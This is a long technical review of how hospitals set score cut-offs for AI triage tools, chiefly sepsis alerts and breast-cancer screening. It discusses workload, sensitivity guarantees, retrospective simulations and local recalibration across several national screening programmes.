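A workload target makes the best use of reviewers' time if they see only the cases that the software sends them. In a hospital ward, other requests often compete for that time. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) model staff as checking a flagged patient with a probability of 60% and an unflagged patient with a probability of 10%, for example because a colleague asks them to. When there are more requests than slots, the slots go to requesters at random.

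Their example has 10 slots, 100 people whose need for care is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model that ranks them perfectly. With no flags, the 10% base rate already produces 10 requests, so a rule that matches requests to capacity flags nobody. The people served then have an average need of 0.5, for a total of 5. If the software flags the top 30%, there are about 25 requests: 18 from flagged people with an average need of 0.85 and 7 from unflagged people with an average need of 0.35. A random 10 of these have an average need of 0.71, for a total of 7.1. Flagging more people than the service can handle works better because people with more need take slots that would otherwise go to people with less.

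Chan and colleagues prove that the best cut-off in this model is the lower of two. The first produces just enough requests to fill the available slots, and the second maximises the average need among the people served. When unflagged people never take slots, the first is always best. This supports a simple workload target in programmes where reviewers read only what the software selects.

They then simulated an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment, using records from eight New York hospitals. In each simulated shift, a physician assistant was responsible for 200 patients and could check between 10 and 100 of them. Cut-offs that always flagged the top 20% or the top 40% found up to 40% fewer sepsis cases than the best cut-off. Matching the cut-off to capacity worked well when the assistant could check many patients but poorly when they could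 check only a few. For the sepsis score sold by the health-records company Epic, their formula puts the boundary between many and few at about 28 checks per shift.

The choice of model also depended on capacity. With 10 to 30 checks per shift, a model with an AUC of 0.806 found up to 22.8% more cases than the Epic score, which had an AUC of 0.826. At low capacity the cut-off is high, and the model with the lower AUC ranked patients better in that range.

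The size of these effects is uncertain because a clinical collaborator supplied the 10% and 60% figures and nobody tested the cut-offs on a ward. The effects also depend on slots being allocated at random. If staff always checked the highest scores first, requests from low-risk patients would do little harm, and the hospital could flag everyone and let staff work down the list. In further simulations where staff gave partial or full priority to high scores, the cut-off from the random-allocation model was still close to the best one, except at very low capacity.

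### Two cut-offs and one review budget

When software automatically clears low-scoring cases and acts on high-scoring ones, the review budget has to cover the cases in between. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, try many pairs of cut-offs and keep those that give the best result for each amount of review. They simulated 10,000 cases with most scores near 0 or 1. With 20% of cases under review, the best pair gave an F1 score of about 0.93. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive decisions that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Reviewing more cases brought smaller and smaller gains.

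They also applied the method to scores from their own record-matching system, where reviewing fewer than 3% of pairs gave an F1 above 0.985. They had no correct answers for these pairs, so they estimated F1 by assuming that the scores were calibrated and the reviewers perfect. Their formal objective counts only true positives, so software could maximise it by calling every case positive without any review. The F1 results avoid this problem because false positives lower F1.

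Muric and Minton show that if both kinds of error are equally bad, a limited review budget should go first to the cases with probabilities closest to 50%, where the software is most likely to be wrong. If, as earlier, a missed case is as bad as 500 reviews and a false alarm is as bad as 20, the expected loss on an unreviewed case with probability p of being positive is the smaller of 500p and 20(1 − p). This loss is greatest when p is about 4%, so people should review cases near 4% first, even though the software gives each one about a 96% chance of being negative.

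The budget must also cover cases the software marks as urgent if a person has to deal with them. According to *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026), counting such cases as resolved by the software understates the clinical workload.

### Why sensitivity takes longer to measure

A hospital can set a threshold to meet a workload target within days, because it needs only the AI's scores. With 2,000 recent cases, it can find the cut-off for the top 30% and expect the true share of cases above that cut-off to be within about two percentage points of 30%. A programme that screens 100,000 women a year collects 2,000 cases in about a week.

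At 6 cancers per 1,000, those 2,000 cases contain only about 12 cancers, which the programme has yet to identify. Biopsies confirm some within weeks, but interval cancers may not appear until shortly before the next screen. Leaving out interval cancers could make the cut-off look better than it is, because AI may also give low scores to the cancers that radiologists overlooked. In the Norwegian data, interval cancers were about a fifth of the known cancers. Once the system is in use, if nobody reviews the cases below the cut-off, few of the cancers among them are ever confirmed, so the programme's own records will tend to overstate sensitivity.

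The number of positives needed follows from a short calculation. Suppose the true sensitivity is s. The chance that all of n positives score above the cut-off is sⁿ. To be 95% confident that sensitivity is at least 99%, this chance must be no more than 5% when s = 0.99:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1.

The programme therefore needs a sample of 299 cancers, all scoring above the cut-off. At 6 cancers per 1,000 screens, that takes about 50,000 screens.

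| Sensitivity to show with 95% confidence | Positives needed, with none missed | Screens at 6 cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 4,800 |
| 95% | 59 | 9,800 |
| 99% | 299 | 49,800 |
| 99.5% | 598 | 99,700 |

If one positive falls below the cut-off, the number of positives needed to show 99% sensitivity rises from 299 to 473, which takes about 79,000 screens to collect. Even with a true sensitivity of 99.9%, there is about a one in four chance that at least one of 299 positives falls below the cut-off and the test fails. A hospital can save time by using confirmed cancers from its archive, provided that they come from similar patients and the same equipment.

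These are the smallest samples that can work, and they produce a cautious cut-off. With only 59 positives, the cut-off for 95% sensitivity has to be their lowest score. In the ten-band example, that score would typically fall in band 5, so people would review about 56,000 cases, compared with 33,300 if the institution knew exactly how positives score. More confirmed positives can therefore reduce the workload as well as the uncertainty.

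### Guarantees for new cases

The step-by-step rule for a sensitivity target meets the target on past cases but often misses it on new ones. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested the rule on 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 cases each, with a 5% limit on the more serious error, which in triage is a missed case. Only about half of the resulting cut-offs kept the true error rate within the limit. Cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data to test a rule on cases left out, did no better. This happens because the rule brings the error rate in the sample as close to the limit as it can without exceeding it, so small chance differences can put the true rate on either side.

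They remedy this by leaving a safety margin. They set aside some positives that the model has not trained on, and calculate how many of these can fall below the cut-off while keeping the risk of breaking the limit under, say, 5%. This works with any model that produces a score, but rare events can leave too few positives to set the cut-off. One of their data sets had 6,365 records and only 60 outbreaks of state-led mass killing. Their method uses half of the positives for training, which leaves 30 for the cut-off, but a target of finding 95% of outbreaks with 95% confidence requires at least 59. They suggest a looser target of finding 80% with 90% confidence, if users can accept false alarms on up to 40% of the other records. *HNPclassifier* (2026) extends the method to several ordered classes, such as levels of severity, and separately limits how often cases in each class are rated too low.

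A weaker guarantee allows a higher cut-off. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a method that keeps the average error rate below a chosen level, without assumptions about how the scores are distributed. The average is over repeated samples, so any one cut-off may still miss its target. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) gives the formula for the share of an object's pixels that software fails to mark in an image. For missed cases, it reduces to

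(positives below the cut-off + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ permitted miss rate.

The added 1 treats the next positive as a miss. With hundreds of positives this hardly matters, but with a few dozen it can change the cut-off.

Mukherjee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *OraRefer*, compare both guarantees in screening for mouth cancer and the abnormalities that can precede it. Their model scores patients from smartphone photographs and risk factors such as smoking. They had data on 714 patients, 381 of whom had one of these conditions, and used 60 to 62 of those positives to set each cut-off for a target of 90% sensitivity. The second column below gives the calculation for 61 positives, and the last two give the results on patients not used to set the cut-offs.

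| Guarantee | Positives allowed below the cut-off, of 61 | Sensitivity found | Specificity found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (step-by-step rule) | 6 | not reported | not reported |
| 90% on average | 5 | 90.6% | 79.3% |
| 90% with 95% confidence | 2 | 95.0% | 61.0% |

The stronger guarantee would send about 130 of the 333 patients without either condition for an unnecessary referral, compared with about 69 under the weaker one. But the weaker guarantee holds only on average, so results at individual clinics can be poor. If many clinics each set a cut-off using 61 positive cases and the weaker guarantee, about four in ten would end up with a true sensitivity below 90%. A clinic that must answer for its own patients therefore has reason to prefer the stronger guarantee, and can reduce unnecessary referrals by collecting more positive cases.

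Some guarantees instead limit the share of positives among the cases that nobody reviews. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, apply such a guarantee to alarms that warn of a dangerous heart rhythm, 71% of which are false in their data. With 95% confidence, they keep the share of genuine alarms among those suppressed below a chosen limit. At a limit of 5%, their system suppressed 74.8% of false alarms and 1.5% of genuine ones in the main test. They could rarely guarantee a limit of 2%, mainly because they had too few labelled alarms.

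This kind of limit can look stricter than it is, especially when the condition is rare. When Syed and Yasaei raised it from 5% to 10% in a larger set of test runs, the share of genuine alarms suppressed rose from 2.4% to 16%. In the ten-band example, where the condition is rare, a cut-off after band 9 leaves 90,000 cases unreviewed. Only 0.13% of them are positive, but they include a fifth of all the positives.

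Trying many cut-offs on the same data also weakens a guarantee, since one of them may look safe by luck. Syed and Yasaei corrected for this by requiring stronger evidence for each cut-off when they tested more of them. They could guarantee the 5% limit in 14 of 15 runs with 59 candidates, but in only 11 of 15 when a second score, for signal quality, raised the number of candidates to 885. The share of positives among unreviewed cases is also harder to control because it can rise or fall as the cut-off rises, whereas the number of positives below the cut-off can never fall. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that for such measures the average error may exceed its limit by an amount on the order of √(log m / n), where m is the number of candidate cut-offs and n the number of labelled cases. With m fixed, halving this excess takes four times as many labelled cases.

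All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. For a sensitivity guarantee, only the positives need to be similar, so it still holds when prevalence changes if positives score as before. A limit on the share of positives among unreviewed cases can fail when prevalence rises, because that share rises too. New equipment can invalidate both guarantees, and the hospital then needs confirmed positives from the new machines to reset the cut-off.

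## Simulations on past cases: moving the cut-off and counting what is lost

Screening programmes keep old mammograms and can find out which women later had breast cancer. Researchers can therefore try a cut-off on past cases without putting any patient at risk. The usual design has four steps:

1. Run the AI on archived mammograms with known outcomes.
2. Choose a cut-off and treat every mammogram below it as normal.
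3. Count the readings this would have saved.
4. Count the cancers among the unread mammograms, then move the cut-off and count again.

Researchers keep the radiologists' original decisions for cases above the cut-off. In 2019, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues applied this design to mammograms that 101 radiologists had read in earlier experiments. If a mammogram's AI score fell below the cut-off, they replaced the radiologist's score with the lowest level of suspicion. They tried all nine cut-offs between the ten score bands and compared the radiologists' average AUC before and after the replacement.

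The AUC changed by less than 1% at every cut-off except the highest, although a cut-off after band 5 left 7% of the cancers unread. This was partly because the unread mammograms also included false alarms, and partly because radiologists had overlooked some of the same cancers. The paper shows one such cancer, which the AI put in its two lowest bands and none of six radiologists had recalled. Because the AUC can stay steady while cancers are lost, a count of the lost cancers is more useful for choosing a cut-off.

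### Five simulations of unread mammograms

Four larger simulations followed. *Effect of artificial intelligence-based triaging of breast cancer screening mammograms* (Dembrower, Wåhlin and Liu, 2020) used data from 547 women with cancer and 6,817 healthy women, and gave the healthy women extra weight so that cancer was about as rare as in real screening. Raya-Povedano and colleagues used 15,987 examinations from Córdoba, Spain, according to a 2021 report by the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Larsen and colleagues used the largest archive, from Norway. *An Artificial Intelligence-based Mammography Screening Protocol for Breast Cancer* (Lauritzen, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2022) used 114,421 screenings from the Danish capital region, where the screening programme later began using AI routinely.

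| Study | Left unread | Readings saved | Cancers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2019 | Scores 1–2 | 17% | 1% of 653 |
| | Scores 1–5 | 47% | 7% of 653 |
| Dembrower and colleagues, 2020 | Lowest 60% | 60% | No screen-detected cancers |
| | Lowest 70% | 70% | 0.3% of screen-detected cancers |
| | Lowest 80% | 80% | 2.6% of screen-detected cancers |
| Córdoba, from AuntMinnie, 2021 | Least suspicious examinations | 71.5% | No count; sensitivity "noninferior" |
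| Larsen and colleagues, 2022 | Scores 1–5 | 50% | 17 of 752 (2.3%) |
| | Scores 1–7 | 70% | 33 of 752 (4.4%) |
| | Scores 1–9 | 90% | 99 of 752 (13.2%) |
| Lauritzen and colleagues, 2022 | Scores below 5 | 62.6% | 779 found, compared with 791 |

The last column measures different things in different rows. The 2019 study included cancers that doctors had found by touch or ultrasound, so its 7% probably overstates what a screening programme would lose. In Córdoba and Denmark, the simulated AI also recalled some women with very high scores, and the cancers found this way offset those missed in unread exams. The Danish difference of 12 is therefore a net figure, and the new process may have missed more than 12 of the cancers that radiologists had found. "Noninferior" means only that sensitivity did not fall by more than a margin set in advance.

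At a saving of 70%, the loss is 0.3% in one study and 4.4% in another. Chance could explain much of this gap, because the 95% confidence interval around the 0.3% runs from 0 to 4.3%. The populations and software also differed. The three studies that name a version of Transpara each used a different one (1.4, 1.6 and 1.7), so their results apply to the software of that time. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, was among the institutions behind the 2019 study.

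The Norwegian figures also show that raising the cut-off saves fewer readings per missed cancer when the cut-off is already high. Each unread mammogram saves two readings. Moving the cut-off from 5 to 7 saves about 3,100 readings for each additional cancer missed, and moving it from 7 to 9 saves about 750.

Most studies do not move the cut-off. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review of twelve studies of commercial systems, reports that all but one used either the vendor's default or a cut-off fixed in advance on other data. Fixing the cut-off in advance avoids choosing one that only looks good by luck, but a hospital that wants a different balance between workload and missed cases learns little from results at a single cut-off.

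### Where a second reading finds cancers

Larsen and colleagues also tried giving some mammograms one reading and others two. In each arrangement below, nobody reads scores 1 to 5.

| Scores 6 to 7.5 | Scores above 7.5 | Readings saved | Cancers found, of 752 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | One reader | 75% | 651 |
| Two readers | One reader | 63% | 655 |
| One reader | Two readers | 63% | 731 |
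| Two readers | Two readers | 50% | 735 |

The second and third rows need the same number of readings, but the third finds 76 more cancers. Compared with the first row, a second reader for the middle scores finds one extra cancer per 7,700 readings, while a second reader for the high scores finds one per 380. A programme short of radiologists would miss the fewest cancers by dropping the second reading of middle scores first.

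Tomosynthesis takes X-rays from several angles and reconstructs the breast in slices, which shows more cancers but takes longer to read. In *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence* (2025), researchers simulated concentrating this reading time on women with high AI scores. With a cut-off of 5, radiologists would find 8.26 cancers per 1,000 women, for about the same work as double-reading ordinary mammograms. They would find 8.46 if they double-read everything, including tomosynthesis for every woman.

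### Gross and net losses

*Triage with AI* (2025) presents a method for choosing a cut-off that allows for the unread cancers radiologists would have missed anyway. The researchers scored 114,229 mammograms from 2006 to 2023 with Mirai, an open-source model, and calculated four quantities:

- the caseload reduction rate, which is the share of mammograms nobody has to read;
- the gross false omission rate, which is the share of unread mammograms from women with cancer;
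- the net false omission rate, which counts only the cancers that radiologists would have caught in ordinary care;
- an adjusted net rate, which assumes that radiologists with fewer mammograms to read find 30% more cancers among them.

| | Cut-off 0.05 | Cut-off 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Caseload reduction | 36% | 75% |
| Gross false omissions | 49 (0.12%) | 223 (0.26%) |
| Net false omissions | 30 (0.07%) | 141 (0.16%) |
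| Adjusted net false omissions | 0 | 121 (0.14%) |

The abstract gives the net rate at 0.20 as 0.017%, but the table gives 0.16%, which matches 141 cancers among about 85,700 unread mammograms.

In the earlier notation, the gross rate is the average of p among unread cases, and the net rate is the average of pd. At both cut-offs, radiologists had caught just over 60% of the cancers that would go unread. Judging the software on the gross rate would therefore count many cancers against it that ordinary screening also misses.

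The researchers chose the 0.20 cut-off with Youden's index and describe it as mathematically optimal, which is true only for an institution whose costs happen to match the prevalence. They chose 0.05 because the adjusted net loss there is zero, meaning that AI triage would add no missed cancers overall.

That zero depends on the assumed 30%. At the higher cut-off of 0.20, the adjustment reduces the loss by 20 cancers, which is consistent with radiologists finding 30% of about 67 cancers they had overlooked among the mammograms they still read. By the same calculation, they would have overlooked about 130 at the lower cut-off and would need to find 23% of these to make up for the 30 lost. At the higher cut-off, even finding all 67 would not make up for the 141 lost.

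An institution can also choose between cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.20 without assuming any improvement. About 44,500 mammograms scored between the two, and radiologists had caught 111 cancers among them, or about one per 400 mammograms. If finding one cancer is worth more than 400 readings, it makes sense on average for people to keep reading the mammograms in this range.

Net loss can be much smaller than gross loss when the AI removes only a second reading. Murphy reports in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* that Mesurolle and colleagues tested AI triage on 55,589 French mammograms from 42,419 women, in a study published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2026. In France, a second radiologist reads only the mammograms that the first has called normal or benign, and the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2024) limits the study to these mammograms.

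The AI, a system called MammoScreen, classed 76.6% of the mammograms as low risk. Murphy credits the AI with 183 additional recalls and 12 additional cancers, but the registry entry describes a study of what human second readers had found, so the recalls were more likely theirs. Only one of the 12 cancers was in the low-risk group. If the second readers found these cancers, they read about 42,600 low-risk mammograms to find one and 13,000 other mammograms to find 11.

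RT Medical reports interval cancer rates of 0.47 per 1,000 in the low-risk group and 2.16 per 1,000 in the rest, which is about 20 and 28 cancers. A perfect second reader might therefore have found about 21 cancers in the low-risk group, but the actual second readers found one. The 77% reduction applies only to second readings. Every woman would still have a first reading, so the total number of readings would fall by no more than 38%.

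### Matching the AI to one reader or to two

When AI replaces one of two radiologists, its cut-off determines how many mammograms it flags for further discussion. The cut-off can be set so that the AI alone is as sensitive as one radiologist, or so that the AI and one radiologist together are as sensitive as two radiologists. Researchers compared these choices in a 2023 simulation on Stockholm mammograms, using Lunit INSIGHT MMG and counting every cancer diagnosed within 23 months of screening.

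| Readers | Sensitivity | Mammograms flagged by either |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 69.7% | 4.4% |
| Radiologist 2 | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Both radiologists | 78.6% | 6.1% |
| Radiologist 1 and AI, matched to one reader | 82.4% | 12.6% |
| Radiologist 1 and AI, matched to two readers | 78.6% | 7.0% |

Matching the AI to one radiologist doubles the number of flagged mammograms, while matching the pair increases it by 15%. The reason is how much the readers agree. The two radiologists flagged 6.1% of mammograms between them, but would have flagged 9.0% if they had never flagged the same one. The AI flags many mammograms that the radiologist does not, so its false alarms mostly add to the radiologist's.

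In a programme with about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, the more sensitive setting would flag 56 more mammograms per 1,000 women and find 0.3 more cancers, which is nearly 190 extra flags for each additional cancer. The gain disappears if the consensus meeting dismisses the AI's findings.

Larsen and colleagues matched the AI to a radiologist in another way, by letting it flag the same share of mammograms, 5.8%. The share of examinations going to consensus rose from 8.8% to 10.4%. Letting the AI flag its whole top band instead raised that share to 14.2%, which sent 4,670 more examinations to consensus and found eight more of the known screen-detected cancers.

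An AI can have the same sensitivity as a radiologist and still find different cancers. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, Danish researchers set the cut-off for Lunit's software so that its sensitivity matched the first reader's. The software found 5.8% fewer screen-detected cancers than the first reader and 15.6% more interval cancers. That cut-off was about 80, far above the default of 10 for Lunit INSIGHT MMG, so a vendor's default can be far from the cut-off that matches a particular programme's readers.

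### Readings saved and hours saved

Simulations usually count readings, but discussions and recalls take much longer. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated replacing the second reader with Google's software at five British screening services. Initial readings fell by 46.4%, but cases going to arbitration, where further readers settle a disagreement, rose by 60.3%. Counting each arbitration as five readings, they estimated that total reader time would fall by 32.1%.

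The time saved also depends on the type of image. In the Córdoba simulation, AI triage with tomosynthesis needed 72% fewer readings than double reading of ordinary mammograms. Because each tomosynthesis reading takes longer, total reading time fell by only 30%, from 222 to 156 hours.

The time radiologists spend on extra recalls can cancel out the reading time that AI saves. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, collected staffing figures from all 16 Norwegian breast centres. Reading screening mammograms took 6.5 working years in 2024, or 9% of the radiologists' total work, so replacing one of the two readers with AI would save about 3.3 years. Further tests take about an hour of a radiologist's time per recalled woman. A rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would add 4.6 years, more than the AI saves. By the same arithmetic,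 a recall rate of about 4.9% would cancel out the saving.

These figures use one minute per reading to avoid underestimating the work. Using the measured average of 41 seconds would make the saving even smaller. However, the recall rates are assumptions, and in the Danish simulation AI reduced false-positive screenings from 2,107 to 1,578.

### What archived decisions cannot show

Like the ten-band example, these simulations assume that people read the remaining cases as before, even though the cut-off makes cancer more common among those cases. In the Norwegian archive, one examination in 164 led to a screen-detected cancer. Among the examinations people would still read, the rate would be about one in 51 with a cut-off after band 7 and one in 19 with a cut-off after band 9.

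Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues expect this to help, since people find abnormalities more easily when they are common. They also suggest that radiologists could recall women more readily to make up for the unread cancers. But high-scoring mammograms are probably slower to read, as Larsen and colleagues point out, and a day of difficult cases might tire readers more. We cannot tell from archived decisions which effect is larger, because the radiologists were reading the old mixture of cases.

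Archives also contain little information about mammograms that only the AI flagged. An archive records the results of further tests for women whom a radiologist recalled, but the other women had no further tests at the time, so it shows a cancer in them only if one appeared later.

Larsen and colleagues handled this uncertainty by calculating two extremes. When AI replaced one radiologist and flagged 5.8% of mammograms, the process found 721 of the known screen-detected cancers. Another 77 mammograms sent to consensus came from women who later had an interval cancer. Sensitivity would be 75% if the consensus meeting dismissed all 77 and 83% if it recognised every one. Double reading achieved 78.6%, so the simulation does not show whether the change would find more cancers or fewer.

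Even the lower figure favors the AI. It includes some cancers that the AI and the second radiologist flagged but the first radiologist did not, on the assumption that the meeting would still have recalled these women.

Flagging a woman who later develops cancer also does not prove that the AI detected that cancer. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI flagged 25.0% of women who went on to have an interval cancer, but only 58.1% of these flags marked the exact place where the tumour appeared. Counting only those correctly placed flags, the AI identified about 15% of interval cancers. A flag elsewhere in the breast might lead to tests that miss the tumour.

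Confirming that an AI flag was a false alarm can take years. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 Norwegian study, selected mammograms that the AI had scored in the top 5% but both radiologists had called negative. It counted a mammogram as cancer-free only if the woman's next two screening rounds were also negative, which could take up to six years.

### How follow-up changes measured sensitivity

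The longer researchers follow the screened women, the more cancers they have to count. *AI as an independent second reader* (2025) shows this effect in 42,236 Dutch mammograms with four years of follow-up. The table gives sensitivity recalculated from the paper's counts, first with screen-detected cancers alone and then with later cancers added.

| Cancers counted | Total | Found by two radiologists | Found by one radiologist and AI |
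|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected | 291 | 291 (100%) | 282 (97%) |
| With interval cancers | 393 | 291 (74%) | 311 (79%) |
| With all later cancers | 580 | 291 (50%) | 349 (60%) |

Two radiologists score 100% in the first row by definition, because a screen-detected cancer is one found through their readings. When cancers diagnosed later are also counted, one radiologist with AI scores higher than two radiologists. The final reported gain is 8.4%, slightly less than the table suggests, perhaps because the two radiologists had also recalled a few women whose cancers were diagnosed only later. One radiologist with AI recalled 5.0% of women, compared with 2.9% under double reading, so part of the advantage comes from recalling more women.

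The British data show the same decline for the AI alone. Kelly and colleagues report a sensitivity of 91.3% when only screen-detected cancers count. With the same software, cut-off and mammograms, sensitivity falls to 54.1% when the count covers cancers found over 39 months, including the next screening round. The first radiologist's sensitivity over the same period was 43.7%.

Neither figure is the share of visible tumours that the AI found, because the shorter count leaves out cancers that all the original readers overlooked and the longer one includes tumours that may not have existed at the time of the mammogram. If nobody reads the mammograms that score below the cut-off, the count should at least cover the time until the next screen, when someone may have another chance to find the cancer.

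The length of follow-up also affects sensitivity targets. *Semiautonomous Deep Learning Breast Cancer Rule-out System for Screening Mammography*, a model description published by the Radiological Society of North America, describes a system whose cut-off aims for 99% sensitivity over 12 months. In Britain, where women wait three years between screens, a cancer that appears in the second or third year would not count against that target, even if it was visible on the unread mammogram.

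## Local validation: setting the cut-off on a site's own cases

The simulations so far varied the cut-off within one archive. A hospital that installs the same software has different machines, patients and radiologists, so the same cut-off may flag a different share of cases and miss a different share of cancers. Local validation means checking and setting the cut-off on the hospital's own cases before the AI affects any decisions.

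### Cut-offs set on the wrong cases

Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, measured the harm from setting a cut-off on an unrepresentative sample. They ran three commercial systems (Lunit INSIGHT MMG, Vara and MammoScreen) on 7,790 examinations from women with cancer and 38,509 from healthy women, drawn from three Swedish regions. For each test, they picked a deliberately unrepresentative group of mammograms and found the cut-off at which the AI detected cancer at the same rate as two radiologists. They then applied that cut-off to the target population and compared the results with those from a correctly set cut-off.

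The ranges in the table cover the three systems, and the changes are relative, so −33% means a third fewer.

| Mismatch | Cases used to set the cut-off | Cancers detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Philips images, for use on GE images | −33% to −13% | −78% to −39% |
| | GE images, for use on Philips images | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |
| Examination year | Cancers from later years, healthy women from earlier years | +17% to +19% | +87% to +130% |
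| | Cancers from earlier years, healthy women from later years | −3% to +1% | −13% to +6% |
| Age | Women aged 40–49 only | +19% to +36% | +130% to +232% |
| | Women aged 70–74 only | −9% to −2% | −26% to −11% |
| Breast density | Densest breasts left out | +6% to +7% | +27% to +35% |
| Type of cancer | Invasive cancers only | +8% to +9% | +38% to +42% |

The machine's manufacturer mattered most. A cut-off set on GE images found more cancers on Philips images, but for two of the three AI systems it also produced more than five times as many false positives. A hospital risks this error if it replaces its machines and keeps the old cut-off. Buying from the same manufacturer does not rule this out, because the AI systems also performed differently in two regions that both used GE machines.

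The examination years mattered mainly because the regions had changed machine models and software versions in between. A hospital could make the same mistake by collecting its cancer cases and its healthy cases from different periods.

Women with the densest breasts made up only about 3% of those screened. Leaving them out hardly changed the AUC, but it moved the cut-off enough to raise false positives by about a third, which a hospital that checked only the AUC would not notice.

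The sixth mismatch was the length of follow-up. Two radiologists found 93% of the cancers diagnosed within 12 months of a mammogram, but only 54% of those diagnosed within 36 months. A hospital that uses only 12 months of follow-up has to choose a very low cut-off for the AI to match the radiologists' sensitivity, because the radiologists found nearly all the cancers the hospital knows about. Schurz and colleagues recommend 36 months, but the newest usable mammograms are then three years old and may come from machines the hospital no longer has.

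These mismatches are deliberately extreme, and the simulation assumes that AI replaces the radiologists entirely. If a radiologist still read every mammogram, a cut-off that was too high would result in fewer missed cancers than in the simulation.

### Separate cut-offs for separate machines

A programme with several kinds of machine can set a separate cut-off for each. Blum and colleagues tried this on the Swiss mammograms, where a single cut-off of 23 had flagged far more Siemens images than Philips images.

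| Machine | Cancers | Flagged at 23 | Sensitivity at 23 | Own cut-off | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| Philips | 35 | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% |
| GE | 21 | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| All | 130 | 18.6% | 83.8% | – | 12.7% | 85.4% |

With separate cut-offs, the AI flagged about 1,340 fewer mammograms and two more cancers. It flagged four more cancers on images from the Philips machines and two fewer on those from the Siemens machines. It still flagged only 27 of the 35 cancers on Philips images, whereas the radiologists had found 33. The developer had trained the software mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, although its licence covered all three makes in the programme. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using AI on some machines.

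The cut-offs are uncertain. The GE cut-off is based on 21 cancers, and its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 99%. Blum and colleagues had too few cancers to set the cut-offs on one half of the data and test them on the other, so the reported gains may be too large. They also used Youden's index, which implicitly fixes how much a missed cancer counts relative to a false alarm.

Separate cut-offs can also confuse radiologists who see the scores. A score of 20 is above the cut-off for a Philips image but well below it for a Siemens image, so a radiologist who reads both may dismiss a suspicious Philips image because its score looks low.

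A cut-off correction that works for one AI product may be wrong for another. The Swiss programme's software needed a lower cut-off on Philips images than on GE images, but all three systems in the Swedish study needed a higher cut-off on Philips images.

The software on a mammography machine can affect the choice of cut-off as much as the machine's make. A screening service in north-east Scotland used five machines of the same model, on which the AI's developer had not previously evaluated it. The developer's preset cut-off flagged 48% of mammograms, while the service itself recalled 5% of women. When researchers looked for a better cut-off, they found that the share flagged had roughly tripled on four of the machines, each on a different date. The dates matched upgrades to the machines' software. The AI had not changed, and the first reader's recall rate had stayed about the same. The service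 needed a higher cut-off for images taken after the upgrade than for those taken before it.

Together, the new cut-offs reduced the share flagged to 13%. They flagged 277 of the 303 screen-detected cancers, down from 298, so the service would have avoided about 760 flags for each cancer no longer flagged. Whether this is a good exchange depends on dL, the number of reviews worth doing to find one more cancer.

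### Silent running at 12 London sites

A site can use silent running, in which the AI scores current cases but nobody acts on the results, to see how the AI behaves on this month's patients. Archived cases can't show this. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's software silently at two London screening services, covering 12 sites, between November 2023 and February 2024. They had set a cut-off for each service using mammograms from around 2016.

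After about two weeks, they compared the share of women the AI would have recalled with the share the first human reader recalled. The AI's share was two to three times as high, so they raised both cut-offs and continued.

| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations before the reset | 1,358 | 2,320 |
| AI recall rate | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader's recall rate | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Examinations after the reset | 1,862 | 3,726 |
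| AI recall rate | 6.7% | 10% |
| First reader's recall rate | 4.7% | 4.7% |

If the AI had been in use, it would have flagged about 285 cases for recall at service 2 in the first period, compared with 123 flagged by the first reader. Many of the extra cases would have gone to arbitration.

Nobody yet knew which of these women had cancer, so the team set two rules based on proxy measures. The AI's recall rate should be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, and the predicted number of arbitrations should be less than 2.5 times the number with human readers alone. After the reset, the recall gap was 2.0 points at service 1, which just met the first rule. At service 2 it was 5.3 points, so one reset was not enough there.

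Several things had changed since 2016. The services had newer machines, and Kelly and colleagues had already found in their older data that the AI recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer Hologic model, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor. The human readers had also become more specific, especially at service 2. The mix of women varied from week to week, and cancer was more common after the reset than before it.

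The team followed the women for three months and counted 73 screen-detected cancers. The AI's AUC was 0.98, the same as in the older data when they counted cancers the same way. The software was still ranking women well, so the problem was the cut-off. Kelly and colleagues expect that a new cut-off can correct moderate changes like this, but that larger changes in the images may require retraining the AI.

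### What arbitration does to a cut-off

The silent run measured the AI alone, but in British screening an AI flag would usually lead to arbitration before a recall. In a companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from two centres. The developer had chosen each centre's cut-off using 10,000 of that centre's past cases, and said it would do the same for any new British site.

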